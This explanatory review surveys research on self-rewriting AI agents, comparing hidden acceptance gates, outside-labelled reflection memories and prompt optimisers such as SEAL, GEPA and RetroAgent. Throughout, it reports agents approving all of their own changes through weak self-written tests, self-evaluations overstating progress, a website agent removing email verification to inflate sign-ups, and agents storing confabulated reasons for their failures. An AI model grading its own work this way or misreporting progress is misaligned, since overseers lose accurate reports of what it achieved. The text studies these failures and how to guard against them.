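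The bound doesn't show that an agent's own evidence is always this poor. Nobody measured the distance in the Atari experiments, and an agent could increase it by writing better tests. The same reasoning applies to outside checks, which help only if harmful and harmless changes produce different results on them.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) shows how much the available evidence can matter. In its experiment, an agent edited a website's sign-up pages, and a simulator the agent couldn't access calculated how many visitors would sign up. A stronger model judged each change by reading the pages and the edits. It accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 37.5% of those that did, so its two error rates added up to about 78%.

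On a second task, the pages had to meet five written requirements, such as including an email field. The same judge made no mistakes because it could check the pages against these requirements directly. The requirements did not improve the agent's own verdict, which was useless on both tasks because the agent approved every change. On the second task, half of those changes achieved nothing.

### How the sealed gate works

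Guo and colleagues call their gate the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. "Exogenous" means that its evidence comes from outside the agent. The agent still writes and runs its own tests, but they no longer decide which changes to keep. Instead, each round ends like this:

1. SEAL runs the current program and the proposed one on the same fixed set of hidden trials. These are separate from the hidden games that measure final performance.
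2. It calculates the average score of the current program, *b*, and of the proposed one, *c*.
3. It accepts the proposal if c ≥ b − δ. The allowance δ is either a fixed minimum or a set fraction of *b*, whichever is larger.
4. If it rejects the proposal, it restores both the old program and the old tests.
5. It tells the agent only "accept" or "reject".

Restoring the tests is important because the agent could otherwise lose a bad program but keep the easy tests that approved it.

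The allowance prevents SEAL from rejecting a program over a small difference in noisy game scores. But it also lets small losses through, and these could add up because SEAL compares each proposal with the current version rather than with the best one so far. If the allowance were 5%, ten losses of that size would leave about 60% of the original score.

### What happened in Breakout?

Guo and colleagues ran their fullest comparison of gates on Breakout, where the human reference score is 30.5. The table shows the average real score over three runs, and the number after ± is half the gap between the best and worst runs.

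| Model | No gate | Self-test gate with rollback | Sealed gate | Sealed gate with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
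| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models had a higher average with the sealed gate than without a gate. The ranges are wide, though, and three runs per model are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

Stricter rules for the agent's own tests didn't help. One rule allowed only edits that made the tests stronger, and another required each new program to beat a trivial player. Under either rule, four of the six models did worse than with no rule. An agent can follow the first rule by adding demanding tests for situations that rarely come up in the game. Under the second, a program can beat a trivial player while being much worse than the version it replaces. SEAL compares each new program with the version it replaces.

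The sealed gate also raised the final score in nine of 12 comparisons across the other games, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Space Invaders. It made no difference in two and lowered the score slightly in one. The largest relative gain was in Ms. Pac-Man, where DeepSeek's score rose from 204 to 1,092.

### Does it matter if the agent sees the scores?

When Guo and colleagues told the agent its hidden-trial scores after a rejection, Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7 (last column of the table), perhaps because the scores became a new target once the agent could see them.

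The evidence for this effect is weak. The averages for the other five models fell by only about three points overall, and DeepSeek's didn't change. Even Doubao's ranges overlap, because its worst run with hidden scores scored at most about 18 and its best run with revealed scores scored at least about 18.

Other results suggest that revealing a score can be fairly harmless. When Park and Choi used the simulator itself as the gate, the website ended with an average of 113 sign-ups if the agent saw the numbers and 110 if it saw only the verdicts. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one agent rewrites another's code. The rewriting agent saw a numerical grade for each version over a run of 99 proposals, but the improvements still carried over to four benchmarks not used in the selection. Neither result rules out some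 harm, because Park and Choi had only three runs per condition and Srikanth and colleagues didn't test a version with hidden grades.

Telling the agent very little is also a problem, because it can't learn from a rejection alone what to fix. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had an agent write reusable instructions and scripts for professional tasks. A separate session of the same model wrote tests and explained failures, without seeing the agent's reasoning or the official tests. When the work passed this session's tests, the official tests returned a single pass-or-fail result.

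| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 30.6% |
| Background documents | 42.4% |
| Background documents and the official pass/fail result | 41.1% |
| Background documents, the official pass/fail result and the other session's tests | 71.1% |

The pass-or-fail result gave no visible benefit unless the agent also had detailed feedback from the model-written tests. The second and third rows come from single runs. The official tests also determined the final scores, so the 71.1% partly reflects repeated attempts at the same check. But the setup in the third row also allowed repeated attempts, and it scored 30 points lower.

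The model-written tests couldn't replace the official ones. In one task, the agent had to calculate how long a planet takes to orbit its star. Its answer passed all 15 model-written tests but failed one of the four official ones, because the model had allowed a 1% error and the official test required five decimal places. Later, the agent switched to a better method, and its more accurate answer failed the model-written tests because those tests relied on a cruder calculation.

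### How much comes from keeping the old version?

Unlike an unprotected agent, SEAL uses hidden evidence and can restore the old version. To separate these two effects, Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on Breakout with four models, giving each condition the same number of proposals. One condition had a gate that used the agent's own tests but still restored the old version after a rejection.

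| Average over four models | No gate | Self-test gate with rollback | Sealed gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Points lost since the best version | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Agents in all three conditions found programs of similar quality, but those without a gate lost about half of their gains. The self-test gate with rollback accounted for 6.2 points of the 7.7-point improvement, so the hidden trials added only 1.5. With DeepSeek, the self-test gate did slightly better than the sealed gate.

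The two comparisons conflict on whether the agent's own tests are good enough when the system can undo changes. These figures suggest they are, but in the earlier table, the self-test gate lowered the score for three of the five models that finished, and the average was about the same as with no gate. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 with this gate in the first comparison and 19.9 in the second. Because results vary this much between experiments, we can't say how much of SEAL's benefit comes from the hidden trials.

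It would also help to test a gate that rejects the same number of changes at random. Rejecting changes gives an agent fewer chances to overwrite a good program, even if the gate rejects good changes as often as bad ones. A random gate would show how much of the benefit comes from accepting fewer changes.

Self-rewriting agents get many attempts at a task, and simpler methods might do just as well with the same number, so a fair comparison gives both equal budgets. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) criticises earlier work for not doing this. It does find gains in long games, including an 80% improvement over simple search on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

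### When a hidden gate accepts a loss

Hidden trials are only a sample of real performance, so SEAL can also make mistakes. In a longer Breakout run, DeepSeek's second accepted program raised the hidden-trial score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected the next 19 proposals and kept the worse program. It finished only slightly above the unprotected run's 12.2.

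A gate can also work as designed while real performance falls over many rounds. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for programs that have a time limit during testing but not in real use. Suppose a change gains one success within the time limit and loses two that take longer. The timed score rises by one, so the gate accepts the change, but the true score falls by one. After ten such changes, the timed score has risen from 0 to 10 and the true score has fallen from 20 to 10. Tests with a long enough time limit would reveal the loss.

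Testing many proposals creates a similar problem, because harmful changes can pass by chance. If each of 20 harmful changes has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get through. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky result could derail AIDE², because each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the risk of wrong acceptances across the whole run and requires enough evidence for each change to stay within that limit. A stricter limit means the system needs more tests and misses more real improvements.

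### Do other self-rewriting agents behave this way?

None of the other studies repeats the Atari experiment, but Park and Choi's study comes close. Their agent described all 54 of its changes in the main comparison as improvements, although 56% of them did nothing or made the website worse. When the agent's verdict decided which changes to keep, the site reached an average of 95 sign-ups and then fell to 76.7, still well above the 33 it started with. When the simulator decided instead, the site finished at 113. The simulator was a flawed measure too, since it rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which could bring in fake sign-ups.

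*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found a milder problem. Models built agents for business tasks such as reviewing invoices. Each model wrote its own evaluation and kept a new version of its agent only if the score improved. In 86 of 132 builds, the score became nearly perfect, and in 26 it started that way, which left little room for improvement. These evaluations had a median of only 7.5 examples.

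For Claude Opus 4.8, Srivastava and colleagues also scored successive versions on hidden tests. The score on the builder's own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, while the hidden score rose by only 3.2. But the two scores moved in opposite directions in only one of 24 steps. In six others, the builder's score rose while the hidden score stayed the same. The self-written tests therefore overstated progress but seldom led the builder to accept a version that did worse on the hidden tests.

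The Atari agents may have done worse because they had ten rounds to damage a good program, while these builds had only about two steps each. The 24 steps also leave out eight builds whose own scores were perfect from the start. Across three models, letting the builder improve its agent this way had no detectable effect on the final result, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

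Another common problem is that a change fixes the failure that prompted it but breaks something else. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, studied agents that write new rules for themselves after a failure. An outside gate tested each rule by replaying up to three past failures and two cases that had gone well. It rejected 383 rules, of which 211 had improved the result on the original failure but made something else worse. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. Some of the apparent damage may be due to chance, because a small drop on any one measure was enough to reject a rule.

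Systems can prevent the most direct conflict of interest by not letting the agent change the tests used to grade it. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, removes an agent's edits to test files before grading its work. AIDE² also uses a fixed outside grade. It accepted seven of its 99 proposals in the main run, and the final version matched or beat an agent that human engineers had developed over two years. This shows that self-rewriting can work with outside grading, but there was no self-graded version for comparison.

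An agent can still help improve its own evaluator if something else checks the result. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had coding agents and code reviewers evolve together. The system froze one reviewer for each stage of the search and replaced it only if another did better on a held-out set of patches with known outcomes. The coding agents also had to pass ordinary software tests. With evolving reviewers, the best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a system whose evaluation never changed.

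## How do systems fix the outcome first and leave the explanation to the model?

Some systems let code outside the agent decide whether an attempt succeeded, then ask the model only to explain why. The sealed gate in the Atari experiments used outside evidence to choose which program to keep, while the systems below use such evidence earlier, to settle the outcome of an attempt before the model writes about it. These explanations often help the agent more than the label alone, but the gain varies a lot between tasks and models, and some explanations make the agent worse.

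### The design step by step

1. The agent finishes its attempt and submits a result, such as a patch or an answer.
2. Code outside the agent checks the result. It saves a label and the evidence for it, such as the output of a failed test.
3. The storage system locks both, so the agent can read them but can't edit them.
4. The model receives the trajectory, the label and the evidence, and writes only the explanation.
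5. Later searches for past successes or failures use the stored label. If the agent proposes a change to its own prompt or program, outside checks decide whether to keep it.

In pseudocode, the design looks like this:

```
result, trajectory = agent.attempt(task)

# Code the agent can't edit
label, evidence = run_checks(task, result)
record = store.lock(trajectory, label, evidence)

# The model adds text and nothing else
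text = model.explain(trajectory, label, evidence)
store.add_explanation(record, text)

# On later tasks
examples = store.search(new_task, label="success")
keep = score(new_agent, other_tasks) > score(old_agent, other_tasks)
```

The model can write that a failure label is wrong, for example because the tests are out of date. A person may later agree and correct the tests, but the model's explanation can't change the label to a success.

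An agent that has read a failed assertion can write code that satisfies only that assertion, so the last line of the pseudocode scores changes on other tasks, whose evidence the agent hasn't seen.

### One failed patch, two records

Take the patch that fixed a timezone bug but broke three older tests. One of those tests might contain this assertion:

```
assert export(event)["time"] == "2026-03-01T09:00:00"
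```

After the patch, the program returns `2026-03-01T09:00:00+02:00`, so the assertion fails. Here are two records the attempt might leave, both invented for illustration:

| | Agent grades itself | Outside code sets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Success | Failure |
| Evidence | The new test passes | The new test passes, but three older tests fail, with the assertion and the value returned |
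| Explanation | Adding the offset to every timestamp fixed the bug. Do the same for similar bugs. | The patch changed a format that other code reads. Search for that code before editing. |
| Effect on a similar task | The agent finds a success to copy | The agent finds a failure to avoid |

The agent in the first column could have written an honest report of everything it looked at. It saw one relevant test pass and never ran the others.

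The model's explanation can still be wrong when the label is locked. If the model had instead attributed the failure to the old tests, the agent might try to edit them next time. But a search for successful examples would still exclude this attempt, and the checks would still reject the same patch.

### Early systems with known outcomes

STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) is an early training method in which the model writes explanations knowing the answer. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the model fails a problem, STaR adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning ends in the correct answer, STaR trains the model on it with the hint removed. STaR checks only the final answer, so it can also train the model on faulty reasoning.

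ExpeL applied the idea to agents a year later. The agent attempts each training task several times, writing a reflection after each failure, and the environment labels every attempt. A model then compares a failure with a success on the same task to find what the agent did differently, and looks for habits shared by successes on different tasks.

The model uses these comparisons to edit a list of general rules by adding a rule, rewriting one, or voting for or against one. Each new rule starts with two points, gains one for each rewrite or vote in favour, and loses one for each vote against. ExpeL deletes a rule that reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues added the points because even a successful attempt can contain bad decisions that lead to a misleading rule. The agent gets one try at a new task, with the whole list and the most similar past successes in its prompt.

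The environment's labels determine which attempts the agent can copy, but the model votes on the rules. A rule can therefore survive because the model keeps voting for it, even if the rule has never helped the agent succeed.

### How much does the explanation add to the label?

Label-grounded critique memory allows a fairly direct estimate, because Hassell and colleagues compared it with a memory that held labels but no explanations. The agent first answers a set of training questions. A critic, which can be the same model, then sees each question, the agent's answer and the correct answer, and writes a critique with three parts:

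- the correct answer, and whether the agent got it right
- why that answer is correct for this question
- a broader lesson for similar questions.

The critic must restate the correct answer first because, in earlier trials, critics sometimes kept arguing for their own wrong answer after seeing the correct one. When a new question arrives, the agent receives the five most similar training questions, with their answers and critiques. In the fullest version, it also receives a summary of all the critiques.

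Hassell and colleagues report in their revised abstract that this version scored, on average across tasks and models, 8.1 percentage points higher than the same models without memory and 4.6 points higher than models with a memory of only questions and correct answers. The labelled examples therefore account for about 3.5 points of the gain and the critiques for the other 4.6.

The 4.6 points may slightly overstate how much the explanations help. Critiques also record whether the agent's first answer was right, which the label-only memory leaves out, and the figure is for the best of three ways of using critiques.

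The average also hides large differences. An earlier version of the paper gives results by task, and these rows show the range:

| Model and task | No memory | Labels alone | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, predicting which anime a user watches | 47.9% | 51.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ranking items by several conditions | 56.8% | 65.2% | 56.8% |
| o4-mini, judging medical statements | 62.0% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
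| Mixtral 8x22B, matching medical articles to papers they cite | 60.4% | 70.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same matching task | 83.6% | 83.6% | 62.4% |

In two of these rows, the critiques cancelled the whole benefit of the labels, and in the last row they lowered Llama's score by 21 points. o4-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 68.8% over all seven tasks with labels alone and 68.9% with both labels and critiques. The critiques still reduced the reasoning that such models wrote before answering by up to 85.4%.

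The quality of the critic seems to matter. On the ranking task, Mixtral scored 60.8% with labels alone, 71.2% with its own critiques and 85.6% with critiques by o4-mini. All three setups used the same correct answers, so the difference between the last two scores comes from the critiques.

Explanations can also make a label more persuasive, which is dangerous when the label is wrong. Hassell and colleagues gave models a critique of the very question they had to answer, arguing for either the correct answer or a wrong one, and measured the difference in accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini matched medical articles to papers, the difference was 6.4 points with only a label and 70.8 with a critique. On the preference tasks, it was about 100 points with either, meaning that the model almost always gave the answer it was shown. A critic that starts from a wrong label could therefore do more damage than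 the label alone.

### Testing the explanation too

A critique in memory can go on influencing the agent even if it never helps. Reflective prompt optimisers avoid this by turning the explanation into a new prompt and measuring whether the prompt works. The best-known is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe as a repeated loop:

1. GEPA takes a prompt from a pool of candidates and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
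2. A fixed metric scores each attempt. It can also return text, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A model reads the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and this text. It works out which instructions led to the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate set of tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set. The model can suggest anything in step 3, but its assessment of the new prompt doesn't affect whether GEPA keeps it.

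GEPA chooses which prompt to rewrite from those that do best on at least one task, so a prompt that handles an unusual kind of question can stay in the pool. With the model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the prompt with the highest average.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which trains a model by changing its weights. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO shifts it towards actions from the attempts that scored above the group's average. Over six benchmarks, Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 with its starting prompts, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO did better on one benchmark, a set of competition maths problems (38% against 32%).

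One of GEPA's largest gains was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The starting prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query. GEPA's version includes an explanation that the first search often covers only part of the question, and an instruction to search for the missing part. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the agent should search for the region. With GPT-4.1 Mini, accuracy rose from 38% to 69%.

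The metric determines whether this process produces prompts that help or hurt the model. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so that GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. The winning prompt surrounded the formatting instructions with trivia about honey and dolphins, and the model ended most of its responses with a placeholder instead of an answer.

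*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a skill document, a file of instructions that the agent reads before each task. A separate model proposes edits after reading batches of successes and failures. By default, SkillOpt applies at most four edits at a time and keeps the new version only if its score on separate tasks goes up. Otherwise, it saves the rejected edits and the drop in score so that the model can avoid suggesting them again. Without this record, scores on three benchmarks were 1.6 to 4.6 points lower.

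With GPT-5.5, the average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 82.3%. The finished documents were short and contained only one to four accepted changes. The largest gains were on spreadsheets and office documents, where an agent can lose points by following the wrong procedure or format.

### Correct labels can still select bad advice

Independent tests of these optimisers found smaller and less reliable gains. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA and SkillOpt with two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Fixed rules, not a model judge, scored every answer.

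GEPA raised DeepSeek's mathematics score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from giving its final answers in a form the scoring program could read. On HotpotQA, neither optimiser improved on a one-line prompt. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the relevant paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones, so there was no second search for GEPA to improve.

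SkillOpt's HotpotQA results are more worrying because the edits it accepted lowered scores on new questions. The one edit it accepted for Qwen raised the score on the selection tasks from 62.0 to 77.6 but lowered the score on new questions by 3.2 points. DeepSeek's accepted edit gained 0.8 points on the selection tasks and lost 6.2 on new questions.

As with the acceptance gates, a version can pass by luck. If an optimiser tries *k* versions on *n* tasks and none is really better than the original, the best one will still appear to gain roughly

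(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score between two versions on a single task. In the DeepSeek mathematics run, SkillOpt tested 20 versions on 50 tasks, with σ = 0.24. The formula gives an apparent gain of 8.3 points from luck alone. SkillOpt's selected version had gained 6.0, which shrank to 0.4 on new problems. The formula is only a rough guide, since it treats the versions as independent and successive edits usually have a lot in common.

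More tasks would reduce this error, but scoring every version on all of them takes many runs. GEPA already uses most of its attempts to check prompts rather than to produce feedback. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes variants that run 20 full checks instead of 30 and put more effort into trying different revisions. One or another of these variants scored highest on seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

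Advice can also be too specific to the tasks it came from. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimized an agent's prompt on one set of command-line tasks, then on another. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, mostly through lessons about particular tasks. It seemed to contain details copied from the first set, and performance suffered on the second. Labels from the first set can't reveal this problem because the copied details help on those tasks.

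### Explanations that guide training

Explanations can also affect a model's weights. GRPO normally treats every step in a successful attempt as equally good, even if the agent wandered around before finding the answer. Group-Reflective Self-Distillation, or GRSD, uses explanations to decide which steps deserve more credit. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works:

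1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and a verifier labels each one.
2. The same model explains each attempt, with the label in front of it.
3. A frozen copy of the model compares the explanations of successes and failures, and writes a short guide on what to do and what to avoid.
4. For each step the agent took, the frozen copy calculates how much the guide would change the probability of taking it.
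5. Training gives more weight to steps in successful attempts that the guide makes more likely, and to steps in failed attempts that it makes less likely.

Let *A* be the size and direction of the update that GRPO would apply to an attempt. GRSD changes this for each step to

A × (1 + m),

where *m* depends on the guide. In the experiments, *m* had to stay between −0.1 and 0.1, so the guide could strengthen or weaken an update by at most 10%. It could never make training reward a failed attempt or punish a successful one.

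In GRSD, a language model judges only the explanations. It scores each one from 0 to 3 for being specific, useful and consistent with the trajectory and the verified outcome. The agent also trains on these scores, with a small weight, to write better explanations.

These were the success rates with GRPO and GRSD in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop), along with accuracy on questions that require searching:

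| Model | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% → 92.2% | 43.7% → 43.8% | 64.4% → 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.0% → 86.7% | 42.1% → 46.2% | 65.6% → 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.3% → 92.2% | 46.6% → 50.5% | 74.2% → 82.8% |

WebShop had only 128 test tasks, so the smallest model's gain there is two or three tasks. The ALFWorld gain depended on what the guide contained. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the guide with a standard reference solution, the smallest model scored 85.2%, barely above GRPO. When they built the guide only from explanations of successes, the model scored 88.3%. Comparing successes with failures, as ExpeL had done in 2023, therefore seems to help.

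### Training on the explanation alone

Light and colleagues tested a simpler method they call Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT). An agent tries to fix a software problem, sees the available test results and writes an explanation of its attempt. ROFT then trains the model to predict the words of the explanation, but not to repeat the actions it took. The agent doesn't see its old explanations when it starts a new task, so any benefit has to come through the changed weights.

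ROFT raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved by the small model Qwen3.5-4B from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 rounds of training. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 rounds. The difference is only six issues out of 500, but ROFT was much faster. It reached 49.0% in 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%.

On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO raised the model's score from 23.9% to 25.3%. The score with ROFT is 26.8% in the ROFT paper's abstract but 29.0% in its results section.

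The content of the explanations affects what the agent learns. In one variant, the model explained how it could have solved the task more directly. After training, its attempts took 13.1% fewer turns, although the training did not penalise long attempts.

ROFT also gives some evidence that an outside label is unnecessary. When Light and colleagues withheld the final verdict and let the model explain its attempt from the trajectory and patch alone, it again reached 49.2%. They suggest the trajectory already contained enough evidence, including the output of tests the agent had run itself. Many agents that work outside software have no test output.

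Labels still had some influence on this result. GRPO can't learn from a task unless some attempts succeed and others fail, so to make the comparison fair, Light and colleagues used the true outcomes to select 767 training problems that the original model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. With 500 test issues, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a few points.

Separate runs each trained the model on a single problem that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 rounds, the trained model solved one such problem in 1.75% of attempts and another in 3.29%. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of identical failures, but explanations of those failures can still differ.

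### When the model adds its own score

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a mixed case. The environment determines whether an attempt succeeded, and the agent is rewarded accordingly. The model then estimates how much of the task the agent completed, and this estimate can add to the reward. A shopping agent might get some credit for finding the right product even if it bought the wrong colour.

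Let φ be the model's estimate of progress, from 0 to 1, and Φ the agent's best success rate so far over a group of attempts at the same task. The extra reward is

max(0, φ − Φ).

Suppose the model estimates that a failed attempt completed 70% of the task. If the agent's best success rate is 25%, the attempt earns an extra 0.45. Once the best rate reaches 75%, the same attempt earns nothing extra. A higher best rate also limits the harm from inflated estimates. If the model gave every failure a perfect score, each failure would earn an extra 0.75 in the first case but only 0.25 in the second. This protection is much weaker early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds.

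On WebShop, the self-estimated score did help:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with discounted rewards | 74.7% |
| The same, with extra reward based only on true success | 75.0% |
| The same, with extra reward based on estimated progress | 79.7% |

More than half of the improvement over GRPO came from discounting, which changes how rewards add up over an attempt and doesn't involve reflection. Estimated progress added about five points over the version that used only true outcomes. Results varied by about three points between runs, and there were only three runs per method, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

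The full RetroAgent also stores written lessons, and it comes in two versions. In the first, the model sees the true outcome and an earlier attempt with the opposite result before it writes a lesson. In the second, the model has to predict the outcome, and training rewards correct predictions. The second version scored 82.3% on WebShop, compared with 78.9% for the first.

That reward may be flawed, because its formula multiplies the reward for a correct prediction by the reward for the attempt itself. If failed attempts earn zero, the model gains nothing by recognising a failure, so its best strategy would be to always predict success.

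RetroAgent also uses true outcomes to choose which lessons to reuse. Each lesson starts with a usefulness score of 0.5, which moves up or down with the success of later attempts that used it. The score didn't help on its own. Success on WebShop was 74.7% without lessons, 70.1% when RetroAgent picked lessons only by similarity to the task, and 69.5% when it also considered usefulness. Success rose to 78.6% only when RetroAgent also deliberately tried lessons it had rarely used, perhaps because a lesson's score can't change until the lesson is used.

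### How the systems compare

The systems differ most in what they do after the model writes its explanation. GEPA and SkillOpt test whether the new text improves the score before keeping it. ExpeL, critique memory and ROFT use explanations without that test.

| System | Who sets the label | What the model sees | What the explanation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | A known answer | The problem and, after a failure, the answer | Becomes training text if it ends in the right answer |
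| ExpeL | The environment | A failure and a success on one task, or several successes | Adds or changes rules in the agent's prompt |
| Critique memory | A labelled dataset | The question, the agent's answer and the correct answer | Accompanies similar examples and feeds a general summary |
| GEPA | A fixed metric | The prompt, trajectories, scores and the metric's text | Produces a new prompt, which has to score higher |
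| SkillOpt | A benchmark's scoring program | Batches of successes and failures | Produces edits to a skill document, which has to score higher |
| GRSD | A verifier | Each attempt and its label, then explanations from the whole group | Adjusts the training update for each step by up to 10% |
| ROFT | The software's tests, though one version withholds the verdict | The trajectory, the patch and usually the test results | Becomes training text |
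| RetroAgent | The environment, with a progress score from the model | The trajectory and, in one version, the outcome | Provides extra reward and lessons for later attempts |

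## Is the explanation true once the outcome is fixed?

Models that know an attempt failed still often give wrong reasons for the failure. In the most direct test so far, leading models named the step that caused a coding agent to fail its task in only 7 of 188 answers. A wrong explanation can still be followed by a better attempt, so an improved score doesn't show that the explanation was right.

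### One verdict fits many causes

A label can separate two explanations only if they predict different labels. Let F be a failure, and C₁ and C₂ two possible causes. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after the failure are

P(C₁ | F) / P(C₂ | F) = [P(F | C₁) / P(F | C₂)] × [P(C₁) / P(C₂)].

If each cause would certainly have made the attempt fail, the fraction in the first bracket is 1, and the label doesn't change the odds. In the timezone example, a careless format change and out-of-date tests would both make the attempt fail, and at the same assertion. To choose between them, someone has to check whether any other code still needs the old format.

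A model asked for a reason will usually give one, sometimes even when nothing went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the first mistake in a coding agent's attempts, and included ten attempts that had succeeded. Although the models could answer that there was no mistake, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in eight of the ten. Some of these may have been real mistakes that the agent later corrected, but a human annotator marked a mistake in only one of the ten, and Claude Opus 5.5, working under the annotator's conditions, marked none.

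### Fourteen trials with the wrong object

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) reanalyzed the published logs of Reflexion, in which a GPT-3.5 agent attempted 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. On 50 of these tasks, the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. They called a memory "frozen" if at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of an earlier one, and the memories for 16 of the 50 tasks met that definition.

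Those 16 memories held 121 reflections, and none named the object in its task. In one environment, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the environment restated the correct task at the start of every trial. Dixit and colleagues call this *memory confabulation*, meaning the agent stores a false belief about the task and keeps acting on it.

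A correct outcome label does not prevent a false explanation. If an agent heats a tomato when its task is to cool a mug, the label correctly records a failure each time, but each failure prompts another reflection about tomatoes.

To test whether the memories were harmful, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 environments again with the memory wiped before each trial. The agent still failed to solve 14 of them within ten trials, so bad memories can't be the only obstacle in those. It solved the other two in one trial each, compared with seven and eight in the original logs. Dixit and colleagues take this as proof that memory had been holding the agent back.

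That proof is weaker than it looks, because the original Reflexion agent also had no memory on its first trial and failed both tasks. All the reruns, including one that used ordinary reflections with GPT-4o-mini, solved these two tasks in one or two trials. They might have succeeded where the original agent failed because of luck or some change between the old runs and the new ones.

The paper's main table is also inconsistent. It lists how many trials each of the 16 environments originally took to solve, from 2 to 14, but counts none of them as solved. If the trial counts are right, the agent eventually finished most of these tasks with notes about the wrong object, although the same model failed nearly all of them without notes. One possible explanation is that the analysis paired the reflections with the wrong tasks, which could also produce a count of 0 out of 121. Dixit and colleagues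 don't discuss this. Rerunning the original method with GPT-3.5 would help resolve the discrepancy. Until someone does, the tomato is better used as an example of a false memory than as evidence of how common false memories are.

### Letting code extract the failed steps

The remedy in *Honest Lying* takes part of the diagnosis away from the model. A short program searches the trajectory for actions to which the simulator replied "Nothing happens", and for actions the agent kept repeating. The reflection prompt then gives the model the task and a list of these failures, for example:

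```
Action: put mug 1 in coffeemachine 1
Response: Nothing happens.
```

The prompt tells the model not to invent its own interpretation. The model must write one sentence on why each listed action failed, then a new plan that names the exact objects and places.

With this prompt, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average share of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory.

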